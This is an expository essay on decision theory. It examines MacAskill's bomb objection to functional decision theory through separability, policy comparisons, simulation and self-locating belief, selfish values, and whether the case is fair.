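Guaranteed Payoffs also follows from *separability*, a more general principle about choices made over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a person has a dynamic choice problem when a series of choices serves her concerns badly, even though each one seems to serve them well. Separability requires a choice to depend only on what is still open. An agent partway through a decision tree should therefore choose as she would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. Once the agent has seen the bomb, the rest of the tree is a choice between burning to death and losing $100. Anyone offered that choice by itself would pay the $100, so by separability the agent should pay it here too.

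In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond used separability in an influential argument for expected utility theory. A forum summary with the same title as his paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, describes his framework. Hammond considers trees of choices, chance events with known probabilities, and points where the agent learns an uncertain state of the world. He looks for a rule that names at least one acceptable option at every choice in every such tree. The rule must depend only on the consequences available, so two trees whose strategies lead to the same consequences must have the same acceptable consequences. The agent must also carry out the plan she accepted at the start, and her choices must be separable. From these conditions and an assumption of continuity, Hammond derives that the agent must maximise expected utility.

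*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) describes Hammond's requirement as covering "any continuation decision tree", which is the part of a tree that remains when the agent is partway through it. Hammond has since replaced this requirement with one he calls prerationality.

Critics of separability often start from a puzzle devised by Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities makes both preferences maximise expected utility.

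The conflict with separability appears when the second choice has two stages. The agent first has an 89% chance of leaving with nothing. Otherwise, she may take $1 million for certain or a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11. In advance, she prefers to plan on the gamble, which gives her a 10% chance of $5 million overall. After the first stage, though, she may well prefer the certain $1 million when she considers the choice by itself. Hammond treats this kind of conflict as a reason to reject her preferences. The philosopher Edward McClennen instead rejects separability and lets her stick to her plan.

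Someone persuaded by McClennen could still accept Guaranteed Payoffs. The Allais agent chooses between a certain sum and a gamble, and neither is certain to be worse. More generally, as long as the probabilities in a tree don't depend on what the agent would do later, no good plan includes an act that is certainly worse. Suppose a plan includes one at a point she reaches with probability *p*, and a better act there would bring *m* more. Changing that act raises the plan's expected value by *p* × *m* and alters nothing else. She can see this in advance, without appealing to separability.

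MacAskill gives the example of a person who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. He argues that if she judged by her prior, she would have to choose avocado. Demski replies that the best policy by her prior is to take whichever she turns out to prefer. If the preferred sandwich is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and her prior probability of preferring avocado was 0.7, then always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.7, while choosing by taste has an expected value of 1. Here too, judging by the prior leads her to take the hummus, as Guaranteed Payoffs does.

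In the bomb case, the probability that the agent sees a bomb depends on what she would do if she saw one. Switching from Left to Right saves her $999,900 if she sees a bomb, but raises the probability of seeing one from 10⁻²⁴ to almost 1. Hammond's trees do not allow for this, because the probabilities of chance events in them do not depend on the agent's later choices.

If one adds such a predictor to his framework, his three requirements conflict. The strategy of taking Left is best when judged by its consequences from the start. An agent who carries out her original plan must therefore take Left, but separability requires her to take Right. FDT gives up separability. An agent who follows EDT plans to take Left but abandons the plan when she sees the bomb. An agent who follows CDT does the same if she makes her plan before the predictor makes its forecast.

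Hammond's argument therefore does little to support MacAskill in the bomb case. It counts against agents who violate separability because, in some decision trees, they end up choosing badly by their own standards. But when the tree includes the predictor, an agent who respects separability can expect from the start to lose $100 that she could almost certainly have kept. A critic of FDT can still insist that outcomes that are no longer possible should not affect the agent's choice, but this is close to Guaranteed Payoffs itself, applied to the bomb.

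## The case for Left: comparing policies before the boxes are seen

Defenders of FDT think the agent should ask which policy is best, using the probabilities she had before she looked into the boxes. By those probabilities, taking Left even when it holds a bomb is a far better policy than paying for Right. Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but deny that it matters once the agent can see the bomb.

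### The four policies

The agent may see a bomb in Left or see that Left is empty, and she can take either box in each case, so she has four policies. Let *e* be the predictor's error rate and *D* the loss, in dollars, if she burns. The predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a bomb, and the forecast is equally likely to be wrong whichever policy she has. Her losses are then:

| Policy | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong | Expected loss |
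|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | $0 | *D* | *eD* |
| Left unless there is a bomb | $100 | $0 | 100(1 − *e*) |
| Always Right | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Right unless there is a bomb | $100 | *D* | 100(1 − *e*) + *eD* |

The first two rows give the losses from the earlier calculation of FDT's verdict, which assumed that the agent would take Left if it were empty. The other two rows cover an agent who would pay for Right even if Left were empty.

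Always taking Right is never cheaper than taking Left unless there is a bomb, and taking Right unless there is a bomb is never cheaper than always taking Left. That leaves two serious candidates. Always Left is the cheaper of them when *eD* < 100(1 − *e*), or equivalently when

*D* < 100(1 − *e*)/*e*.

At MacAskill's error rate the limit is about $10²⁶, as before, and *Defending Functional Decision Theory* (2022) gives the same figure.

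*Defending Functional Decision Theory* also relies on the point that FDT saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. But a policy that nearly always does better can still be a bad one if its rare failures are terrible enough, so the argument needs the limit on *D*. That limit is very generous, given the far greater risks that people accept every day.

If an agent gives burning infinite weight, both policies on which she might burn have an infinite expected loss, so FDT recommends Right when she sees the bomb, as CDT and EDT do. The same is true if her priorities are *lexical*, so that she first minimises her chance of burning and considers money only to break ties. FDT therefore recommends Left only to an agent who would accept some tiny risk of burning in exchange for money.

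Infinite weight causes trouble elsewhere, however, because almost everything a person does carries some chance of a fatal fire. Nearly all her options would be infinitely bad, and she could not rank them. With lexical priorities she could rank them, but she would give up any amount of money for the slightest reduction in that chance. Neither view answers MacAskill's objection, since a critic can replace burning with a milder harm, as *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* points out.

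### Taking Left unless there is a bomb

Many readers think it would obviously be better for the agent to look in the open boxes, then take Left if it is empty and Right if Left holds a bomb. Said Achmiz, a critic of FDT, proposed this rule in the discussion of *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*. A LessWrong reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay suggested the same rule in 2026: "Take left, unless you see evidence that Omega put the bomb there." (Omega is the usual name for the predictor in such puzzles.) An agent who follows this rule never burns and pays for Right only when Left holds a bomb.

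This is the second policy in the table, and its weakness is that it affects whether she finds a bomb. The predictor puts a bomb in Left if it predicts that she would take Right on seeing one. Under this policy she would, so she finds a bomb and pays $100 almost every time. Achmiz described the plan as FDT with an exception for the predictor's mistakes, but when an agent who makes that exception finds a bomb, it is there because of a correct prediction.

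The plan does better if the predictor forecasts something else. With *D* at $1,000,000, the expected losses are:

| What the predictor forecasts | Always Left | Left unless there is a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What she would do on seeing a bomb | $10⁻¹⁸ | almost $100 |
| What she would do on seeing an empty box | $10⁻¹⁸ | $10⁻²² |
| What she will actually do | $10⁻¹⁸ | $100 × *m* |

The middle row is the version described earlier in which FDT also recommends Right when the agent sees a bomb. In that version, an agent with either policy finds a bomb only if the predictor errs.

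The bottom row, in which the agent takes Left unless there is a bomb, is odder. Suppose the predictor forecasts her actual choice. If it forecasts Right, there will be a bomb and she will take Right. If it forecasts Left, there will be no bomb and she will take Left. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone does not determine what she finds. In the table, *m* is the probability that the predictor forecasts Right. A defender of FDT who made this calculation in the exchange with Achmiz said that *m* depends on how mean the predictor is. Always taking Left is still cheaper if *m* is above 10⁻²⁰, so Achmiz's plan is better only if the agent can be almost certain that the predictor is kind.

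Achmiz replied that a malevolent predictor is much more dangerous to someone who always takes Left, because it can kill that person but can only take $100 from someone who would pay to take Right. The defender answered that the stated failure rate excludes this, because putting a bomb in Left for someone who would take Left counts as an error. That is correct for the case as MacAskill wrote it, but it means that always taking Left is safe only if the agent can trust the failure rate.

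### Judging by the prior

Even if always taking Left is the best policy in expectation, it does not follow that the agent should take Left now. Demski connects the two in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He holds that a decision theory does well on a problem if its followers get the highest expected utility according to the prior that defines the problem. He offers this standard in answer to MacAskill's complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear in what sense FDT gets the most utility.

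He adds that the result does not depend on FDT's suppositions about functions with impossible outputs. It also appears in the standard framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a decision is a table of acts and states, and the probability of each state does not depend on the act. In a table of policies, whether the forecast is right can serve as the state because its probability is the same for all four policies, while the probability that the bomb is present depends on the policy. Using the forecast's accuracy as the state gives the table of policies above, in which always taking Left has the lowest expected loss.

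A Savage table can also start after the agent has looked. It then has a single state, in which Left contains a bomb and Right costs $100, so Right is the better act. Demski objects that this table leaves out the predictor, which is the interesting part of the problem. A critic will answer that the predictor has finished and that nothing else in the problem is undecided. Savage's framework therefore shows that FDT's calculation is orthodox, but it doesn't show which table the agent should use.

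Suppose there is no predictor, a bomb has ended up in Left by accident, and Right still costs $100. The agent should take Right on all three theories, but they differ on whether this is the same problem as MacAskill's. On CDT and EDT it is, because each act has the same consequences and she is equally certain of them. On FDT the problems are very different, because no policy of hers could have made the accidental bomb less likely. An agent who follows FDT therefore still cares about burning, and she takes the bomb only when her willingness to take it would almost certainly have kept it out of the box.

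MacAskill does not find it compelling to assess an agent by how she does in possible worlds other than her own, and he says CDT and EDT could also do well by this standard, depending on which worlds one counts. Demski replies that in many of these problems, an agent following CDT or EDT would choose FDT if she could choose a decision procedure in advance, whereas an agent following FDT would keep it. The case for always taking Left therefore has the advantage of not depending on accepting FDT first. But it concerns a choice made in advance, and a critic can accept it and still say that the agent should abandon the policy when she sees the bomb.

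Vaniver, a MIRI employee who also commented on MacAskill's essay, concedes that the defenders' case so far has been less compelling than it should be. Vaniver thinks they still need to justify moving from considering only the effects of one's choice to considering everything connected with it.

### Sandwiches and what the agent learns

Demski answered MacAskill's sandwich example by pointing out that the best policy, judged by the agent's prior, is to eat whichever of avocado and hummus she turns out to prefer. So the example does not show that judging by the prior makes an agent ignore what she has learned.

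One formula covers both the sandwich and the bomb. Let π be a policy, π(*x*) the act it assigns to observation *x*, and *P*(*x* | π) the probability that someone with that policy observes *x*. Then

expected loss of π = Σₓ *P*(*x* | π) × loss(π(*x*), *x*).

In the sandwich case, the agent's tastes don't depend on how she would respond to them, so *P*(*x* | π) is the same for every policy. She can therefore find the best policy by choosing the best act for each observation separately, as she would if she updated on the observation. In the bomb case, *P*(bomb | π) is *e* if she would take Left on seeing a bomb, and 1 − *e* if she would take Right. The probability of seeing a bomb depends on how she would respond to it, so she cannot choose that response separately.

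A small change gives the sandwich example the same structure. Suppose a café owner predicts customers' choices with 99% accuracy and serves lunch only to those predicted to eat avocado even after discovering that they prefer hummus. A hummus lunch is worth $10 to the agent, an avocado lunch $8 and no lunch nothing. Her expected value is 0.99 × $8 = $7.92 if she would eat avocado and 0.01 × $10 = $0.10 if she would eat hummus. By her prior, she should eat avocado in this version, even though she is already in the café and could have hummus for the same price.

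The café version illustrates MacAskill's objection to Demski's standard. The customer has learned that she prefers hummus, and her policy takes this into account, but it still has her eat the sandwich she likes less. The bomb case raises the same question of whether following such a policy is foolish, but here $2 is at stake.

### A game with one player

Demski also describes the case as a game with one player. Game theorists draw such a game in *extensive form*, as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in payoffs. Points in the tree that the player cannot tell apart form an *information set*, and her strategy must assign the same act to all of them. For the bomb case, the tree has four stages:

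1. The simulated agent sees a bomb and takes Left or Right.
2. With probability 1 − *e* the forecast matches that choice, and with probability *e* it is the opposite.
3. The predictor puts a bomb in Left if the forecast is Right, and leaves Left empty if it is Left.
4. The real agent sees what is in Left and takes a box.

The simulated agent and a real agent who sees a bomb are in the same information set, so any given strategy assigns them the same act. A real agent who sees an empty box is in a different one. There are therefore two information sets and four strategies, and the table of policies lists each strategy's expected loss. Calculating these losses requires no assumption about how likely the player is to be the simulation.

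According to Demski, FDT recommends the optimal strategy in this model, and CDT's recommendation comes from adding a further requirement, *subgame-optimality*. A strategy meets this requirement if it is the best way to continue from each later point, however unlikely the strategy makes that point. The requirement doesn't reduce the player's expected payoff in an ordinary one-player game where she forgets nothing, but in the bomb case it reduces it by almost $100.

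The comparison with subgames is inexact. The real agent's choice in front of the bomb shares an information set with the simulated agent's, and by the textbook definition a subgame cannot separate points in the same information set, so the real agent's choice does not begin one. To judge that choice by itself, a critic has to give the real agent her own information set. The best strategy is then for the simulated agent to take Left and the real agent to take Right if she sees a bomb. Its expected loss is 100*e*, or $10⁻²², lower than that of any policy in the table.

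*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) describes a similar strategy in Newcomb's problem, in which an agent who can tell whether she is in the simulation takes one box if she is and both if she is not. MacAskill's predictor would be wrong nearly every time about how such an agent would respond to a real bomb, so the stated reliability rules her out. But a critic can fairly say that the tree is not neutral, because it puts the simulated and real agents in one information set and so requires them to act alike. MacAskill's objection is about what the real agent should do once the simulation is over.

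The tree also shows how firmly the agent must hold to her policy. Suppose that on seeing a bomb she would take Left with probability *r*, and that the simulated agent makes the same kind of random choice independently. If the predictor makes no other errors, she finds a bomb with probability 1 − *r*, and her expected loss is

(1 − *r*) × (*rD* + 100(1 − *r*)).

With *D* at $1,000,000, an agent who is equally likely to take either box loses $250,025 on average, and one who is 99% likely to take Left still loses about $9,900. She must be about 99.99% likely to take Left to do as well as someone who would pay the $100. MacAskill's failure rate excludes such agents, because the simulation would differ from the real agent too often. Their losses are still a reason to be cautious about recommending the policy to people, since someone who only partly adopts it can do much worse than someone who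 never considers it.

### The ransomware version

*Pragmatic FDT* introduces a second player by comparing the bomb to ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. The company can pay and recover the data, or refuse and suffer a large loss. A refusal also hurts the extortionist, for example through wasted effort and police attention, so the extortionist predicts the company's response and attacks only if they expect it to pay. Paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing corresponds to taking Left with the bomb in it. Once in a trillion trillion times, the extortionist wrongly predicts that a company will pay, and the company refuses and loses its data.

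On this account, the loss comes from following a policy that saves $100 in every other case. The extortion version adds only the extortionist's costs, which give the predictor a reason to follow MacAskill's rule. The comparison makes taking Left look less bizarre, since many people think companies should refuse to pay ransoms.

However, a real company usually has another reason to refuse: to discourage the next attack. MacAskill removed that reason by making his agent the last person in the universe. The equivalent company would be about to close and would never face another attack. If it has already lost access to its data, it is much less obvious that it should refuse to pay $100 to get the data back. Its reputation for refusing was worth having, but the extortionist has attacked anyway, and nobody else will ever learn whether it paid.

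### The gambler and the passenger

Defenders also compare the case to ordinary bad luck. Demski likens MacAskill's objection to a gambler calling a bet irrational after losing it at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. Vaniver, whom *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes with approval, compares it to mocking the victims of an air crash: "what morons, choosing to get on a plane that would crash!"

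Both comparisons rely on the sound principle that a decision should be judged by what the person knew when she made it. But the principle supports MacAskill. The gambler did not know how the dice would fall, and the passengers did not know their plane would crash, but the agent knows there is a bomb in Left before she chooses. If she takes Left, she is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that the plane will crash and boards it anyway. Achmiz makes the same point by imagining that the boxes stay closed until after she has chosen. Left would then be an excellent gamble, and Achmiz would not blame her for losing it.

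Vaniver gives a better comparison in the same comment, a bet in which the loser does choose afterwards whether to pay. A reliable predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. If she calls it correctly she can claim $2, and if she calls it wrongly she owes $1. The predictor honours her claim only if it predicted that she would have paid after losing. With a perfect predictor, an agent who would pay can expect 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 from the bet, while one who would refuse can expect nothing.

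She loses the coin bet. Paying now costs her $1 and brings her nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep the dollar. If she should pay anyway, the rule has an exception with the same structure as the bomb case, because her policy was a good one but did nothing for her this time. But she agreed to the bet, and people who think she should pay may think so because she ought to keep her word. The agent facing the bomb never agreed to anything. The coin bet therefore supports FDT better than the gambler or the passenger does, but not decisively.

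*Defending Functional Decision Theory* argues that the agent is in effect choosing before the boxes are filled, which answers the objection that Left makes sense only for someone who has not yet seen what is in them. The predictor's model of her made the same decision before the predictor filled the boxes, so in deciding now she also settles what the model decided then. This is true of almost everyone who would take Left, and they find the box empty, but not of someone who takes Left and burns. The predictor put the bomb there because it forecast that she would take Right, so either the model decided differently from her or the predictor misread it. Either way, her decision did not settle what was in the box. To defend her choice, one must argue either that she cannot know she is this unlucky agent, or that she should keep to her policy even though she knows it has failed.

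## The reply that the chooser may be a simulation

An agent who takes Left and burns is the one agent in a trillion trillion whom the predictor misread. Some defenders of FDT deny that she can know this when she chooses. They argue that to forecast her response to a bomb, the predictor had to show a bomb to a simulated agent with the same memories and the same belief that she was the last person in the universe. An agent who sees a bomb may therefore be the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, the predictor has not yet decided whether to put a bomb in the real Left box, and will almost certainly leave it empty if she takes Left.

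This is *self-locating uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which of several agents with the same experiences one is. An agent in this position isn't certain what will follow from taking Left, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to her, and FDT cannot violate it by recommending Left. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill stipulates both that the agent is certain of the outcomes and that the predictor simulated her. According to the reply, these stipulations conflict. They do so only if the simulated agent saw a bomb. If the simulated agent saw an empty box, an agent who sees a bomb knows that she is real, but in that version FDT recommends Right anyway.

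### How likely she is to be the simulation

Imagine the whole story happening a million times. A million simulated agents see a bomb, because the predictor always shows them one. If the real agent sees a bomb with probability *r*, then about *r* million real agents see one too. On one standard way of counting, an agent's credence (her degree of belief) in being the simulation should equal the simulations' share of everyone who sees a bomb:

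credence in being the simulation = 1/(1 + *r*)

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) calls this rule *generalised thirding*. Philosophers also call it the self-indication assumption (SIA).

*r* depends on what she would do. If she expects to take Right, she should think that the simulated agent took Right too, so the real agent almost always sees a bomb. Then *r* is nearly 1, and her credence in being the simulation is about 1/2. If she expects to take Left, *r* is 10⁻²⁴, and she should be almost certain that she is the simulation. With an infallible predictor, *r* would be 0 in this second case, and she would be certain.

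Resolving to take the bomb cannot make the chooser safe, because it cannot change whether she is the real agent or the simulation. Her resolution is evidence about how the simulated agent responded, since both go through the same deliberation. A real agent whose simulation took Left almost never sees a bomb.

A rival rule, *halving*, gives different answers from generalised thirding in some other puzzles. If a predictor runs a simulation only when a fair coin lands tails, an agent may be real after heads, real after tails or simulated after tails. Generalised thirding gives each possibility 1/3, so she thinks tails twice as likely as heads. Halving keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and divides it between the two tails possibilities. The choice of rule hardly matters in the bomb case. Under halving, an agent who expects to take Right still has a credence of about 1/2 in being the simulation.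 One who expects to take Left has a credence of 5 × 10⁻²⁵ in being real, compared with 10⁻²⁴ under generalised thirding.

### Two expectations that support themselves

Suppose the agent follows CDT and cares about what happens to the real agent, whichever of the two she is. She considers only the effects of her own choice, and assumes that the other agent will do whatever she expects of herself. If death is again worth −$1,000,000, these are the approximate effects of taking Left instead of Right:

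| What she expects to do | If she is the simulation | If she is real | Weighted by her credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Right | Left saves $100 | Left costs $999,900 more | Left costs $499,900 more |
| Take Left | Left saves $1,000,000 | Left costs $999,900 more | Left saves $1,000,000 |

An agent who expects to take Right thinks she is about equally likely to be real or simulated. By taking Left she might spare the real agent $100, but she might burn, so she takes Right, as she expected. An agent who expects to take Left is almost sure that she is the simulation. If she took Right, the predictor would put a bomb in the real Left box, and the real agent, whom she expects to take Left, would burn. So she takes Left, as she expected.

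The agent who takes Left does so to protect the real agent from the bomb, not to save $100. The bomb would be dangerous only because the real agent would also take Left. Her reasoning is sound if she expects the real agent to take Left, but it gives nobody a reason to expect that in the first place. Someone who finds MacAskill's argument convincing expects to take Right, and learning that she might be a simulation does not change her mind.

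An agent who follows EDT treats her choice as evidence about what both the real agent and the simulation do, so in effect she compares the expected losses of the two policies. She should therefore take Left if she might be the simulation and cares about the real agent. This weakens the critics' point that even EDT recommends Right here, because EDT does so only for an agent who knows that she is real.

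### Why the best policy is only one of several

Jessica Taylor proved in 2016 that causal reasoning of this kind can always support the best policy. Her theorem, in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, is about an agent without memory who passes through a series of states and responds only to what she observes in each. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and the bomb case both have this form if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. In such problems, a causal decision theorist who uses generalised thirding and cares about the final outcome can consistently follow any policy that UDT recommends. She can also consistently follow some policies that UDT rejects.

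The proof considers small changes to a policy. The effect of such a change is the sum of its effects at each point where the agent chooses, weighted by how often she reaches that point. Generalised thirding uses the same weights. So whenever a different act comes out better in the causal calculation, shifting the policy slightly towards that act would improve it. No change can improve the best policy, so no departure from it comes out better in the causal calculation.

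Suppose an agent who always responds to a bomb by taking Right starts taking Left one time in a million. As the simulation, she saves the real agent a hundredth of a cent on average, but as the real agent, she loses about $1 on average. Now suppose an agent who always responds by taking Left starts taking Right one time in a million. Her lapses as the simulation put a bomb in front of a real agent who will almost certainly take Left, which also costs about $1 on average. Neither agent gains from a small change, although switching completely from Right to Left would save almost $100. Taylor compares this to games in which players share a goal but can still settle on a combination of strategies that is not the best one.

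A third self-supporting policy is to choose at random on seeing a bomb, as the agent described earlier does. If she takes Left with a probability of about 0.49995, the possible gain from taking it as the simulation exactly balances the possible loss from taking it as the real agent, so the causal calculation gives her no reason to prefer either box. Yet this probability gives her the largest possible expected loss. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows more generally that the self-supporting policies are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points, where no small permitted change brings an improvement proportional to its size. Such a point can be a minimum of expected payoff as well as a maximum.

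The formal results therefore show only that a causal decision theorist who might be the simulation can take Left without contradicting herself. To explain why she should prefer that policy to the other two, a defender of FDT has to compare the expected losses of all three from the start, which is the argument for choosing policies by the prior. A critic who already rejected that argument has no new reason to accept it.

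### An agent who cares only about herself

So far the agent has cared about the real agent's losses even if she is the simulation. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Wei Dai considered an agent who is instead selfish in what Dai calls an *indexical* way, meaning that she cares about what happens to "me, here", whoever that is. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because the simulation ends as soon as she has chosen. If she is real, Left burns her and Right costs her $100. So she should take Right, however confident she is that she is the simulation.

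UDT cannot express these values. Its utility function ranks possible histories of the world, and a history does not single out anyone in it as "me". The simulated and real agents belong to the same history, so under UDT they have the same goals, and each is in effect altruistic towards the other. Dai concludes that UDT cannot give the intuitively correct answer for an indexically selfish agent. This would be a problem for a theory of human choice, because people plausibly have such values. Dai thinks it matters less for a theory of how AI systems should decide, because there seems to be no good reason to give an AI system such values.

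Bentham's Bulldog makes the same objection to FDT. Decision theory usually assumes self-interest, and a self-interested simulation would not care what happened to the person outside. One answer is that few people are so selfish, and a simulation with nothing to lose could have some goodwill towards the original. An agent who already expects to take Left is so confident of being the simulation that she will take Left if she values the real agent's losses at more than about 10⁻²⁴ of her own. But an agent who expects to take Right would have to value them at about 10,000 times her own to take Left instead.

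Dai's argument assumes that the agent's choice cannot affect whether she is real or the simulation. On EDT, even a selfish agent should take Left, because taking it is evidence that she is the simulation and will lose nothing. A critic can fairly reply that this is a bad reason, because if she is real, she will burn despite that evidence.

Another commenter objected to Dai's view, arguing that before opening her eyes, even a selfish person would want to bind herself to take Left. On this view, Right seems correct only because she failed to make a useful commitment. Dai agreed that the person would have wanted to bind herself, but replied that she did not do so, and that given her values it is now rational for her to take Right. Dai thought the only way to answer this was to show that such values are somehow mistaken. The commenter agreed that Right would be rational for her.

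If she commits to taking Left before the predictor runs the simulation, she causes the predictor to forecast Left, so CDT recommends the commitment too. But if she is already sitting in front of the real boxes with her eyes shut, the simulation is over and a commitment cannot change what is in Left. She would then want to bind herself only if she thought her commitment settled, or at least indicated, what the simulated agent had done. Someone who rejects both FDT and EDT has no reason to think that connection relevant.

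The commenter also suggested that the chooser replace her values with ones that UDT can handle, by adopting a utility function that adds up how well things go for each copy of her. The simulation neither gains nor loses, so only the real agent's losses affect the total, and UDT recommends Left. Dai had answered an earlier proposal of this kind by saying that a person who made the change would no longer be selfish in the original sense, and might reasonably hesitate to acquire what could be quite alien values. That answer applies here too. Dai also doubted that people could make such a change binding without technology for modifying themselves.

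### Whether the simulation is conscious

Bentham's Bulldog responds more directly to the suggestion that the agent might be simulated: "I know I'm not a simulated algorithm." A critic can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so the agent can rule out being the simulation because she knows she is conscious.

Defenders answer that a simulation accurate enough for MacAskill's predictor would reproduce this reasoning too, conclude "I am conscious, so I am real," and act accordingly. If that conclusion leads the agent to take Right, it also leads the simulation to take Right, and the predictor puts a bomb in Left. If the agent's consciousness instead made her act differently from the simulation, the predictor would err more often than MacAskill's failure rate allows.

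The same argument works against any other sign that she is real. Suppose the real room has a blue lamp. If the simulation had no lamp, the predictor never tested how she responds to a bomb when the lamp is there, and FDT recommends Right when she sees it. If the simulation also had a lamp, seeing one is no evidence that she is real.

This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to outwit the predictor, but it doesn't show that the chooser is uncertain. If the simulation has no experiences, then nobody who experiences seeing a bomb can be the simulation. An agent who knows this can be certain that she is real, even though an unconscious program would produce the same words without her grounds for them. Guaranteed Payoffs would then apply to her again, but FDT would still tell her to take Left, because she and the program would still act alike.

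*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes a similar difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma. Two psychological twins wear shoes of different colours, so each can see which twin she is. Their choices still match, but a causal decision theorist no longer thinks she might be the other twin, so she defects. In the bomb case, consciousness would be like the colour of the shoes, because the agent can recognise the difference but it does not affect what either agent does.

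Whether the critic may stipulate an unconscious simulation depends on what consciousness is. Demski suggests in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that whether a being suffers depends on which computations are taking place. If so, a program that reproduced a person's deliberation step by step might well be conscious, and some people think that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must be. On that view, if a predictor as good as MacAskill's works by simulation, the critic cannot stipulate that the simulation is unconscious.

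A conscious simulation creates a different problem for the defenders. Dai assumed that the simulation ends as soon as the simulated agent chooses. If it continued, an agent who would take Left would almost always burn once in the simulation so that the real agent could save $100. An agent who cares about her copies, as UDT requires, and who thinks simulated burning is as bad as real burning should then take Right. The reply therefore works best if the simulation is conscious while she decides and stops before she feels the fire.

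### Predictors who do not simulate anyone

A critic can avoid these questions by removing the simulation, as in Bomb*, where FDT still recommends Left. The predictor might work out which box the agent would take by studying her reasoning in the abstract, without reproducing her experience of seeing a bomb. Since there would be no simulation of her, she would know that she was real and that taking Left would kill her.

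FDT also gives similar verdicts when the predictor is much too crude to have simulated anyone. Replace the bomb with a $120 fine, and suppose that the predictor has only a rough model of how the agent reasons and is right 60% of the time. Always taking Left has an expected cost of 0.4 × $120 = $48. Taking Left unless it holds the fine has an expected cost of 0.6 × $100 = $60. According to FDT, an agent who sees the fine in Left should therefore still take Left and lose $120, though Right would cost her only $100. It is hard to believe that she should wonder whether she is the predictor's rough model.

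*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* nevertheless extends the idea to predictors who simulate nobody. For example, a predictor who is right 60% of the time behaves like one who runs a perfect copy of the agent one time in five and otherwise tosses a coin. More generally, the paper gives the agent some credence in being anything whose behaviour depends on hers, weighted by how strongly it responds to small changes in her policy. If those responses are smooth enough, the best policy is again one that a causal decision theorist can consistently follow.

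If the responses can change abruptly, this does not always work. The paper proves that in some problems, no theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions can support the best policy. The first condition is that an agent must give some credence to being an exact copy of herself, if one may exist, and must think the copy more likely to take an action if she takes it. The second is that she must give no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

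Even where the extension succeeds, it has a weakness as a defence of Left, because the paper looks for beliefs that would justify good policies. An agent facing a predictor who only studied her character has no evidence that she might be part of the predictor's reasoning. That this belief would justify a good policy is not evidence that it is true.

The simulation reply answers MacAskill's objection in one version of his case, in which the simulated agent was conscious, saw a bomb and could not tell that she was simulated. Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply in that version, and an agent who cares about the real person can reasonably take Left, although under CDT she can just as consistently take Right. When the agent knows that she is real, FDT still recommends Left if the predictor modelled her response to the bomb. A defender of that verdict has to argue that she should take Left even though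 she is certain it will kill her.

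## Whether the case is fair and coherently described

Some defenders of FDT object to the bomb case itself. Some call it unfair to the theory, some think MacAskill has not described it fully, and others suspect that readers are reacting to the horror of burning rather than to FDT's advice. People often treat these complaints as one, but they need different answers.

### Fair problems

No decision theory can do best in every problem someone might invent. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT and nothing to anyone else, and followers of FDT would lose out whatever they chose. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT seems to do better than its rivals in *fair problems*. They describe these informally as problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". Newcomb's problem is fair by this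 standard because the predictor responds to whether an agent one-boxes, not to how she decided.

The bomb case also seems to pass. The agent has accurate beliefs about the boxes and the predictor. Her outcome depends on which box she takes and which box she would take if she saw a bomb. A causal decision theorist hypnotized to take Left would find it empty as often as a follower of FDT would. Achmiz and the defender, who argued over the policy of taking Left unless there is a bomb, both call the case fair, though they agree on little else.

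Another participant in that argument thought it unfair to focus on an outcome that the predictor's accuracy makes almost impossible. But the outcome's improbability doesn't make the case unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the predictor treats everyone with the same policy alike. The outcome is also improbable only for an agent who would take Left, since one who would take Right finds a bomb almost every time.

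Some causal decision theorists say that Newcomb's problem is unfair to them. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, a 2017 exchange with an anonymous correspondent, Soares answers that if this excuses CDT, any agent could excuse any bad choice by saying she was at the mercy of her decision theory. A critic can give Soares's own answer to a defender of FDT who calls the bomb case unfair.

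Both sides can accept that the case is fair and still disagree about how well FDT does in it. People who follow FDT do best on average among everyone who meets the predictor, but worst among those who find a bomb.

MacAskill complains in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a class of "fair" problems they cannot define. Yudkowsky and Soares admit the difficulty and give an example in which someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their model FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while followers of CDT and EDT might win. The game seems to meet the informal definition of fairness, because the punishment depends only on what each player does, but it is obviously rigged against Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare her result with that of a CDT agent who must act differently from a copy of himself, but they do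 not know how to find such a counterpart for every unfair problem.

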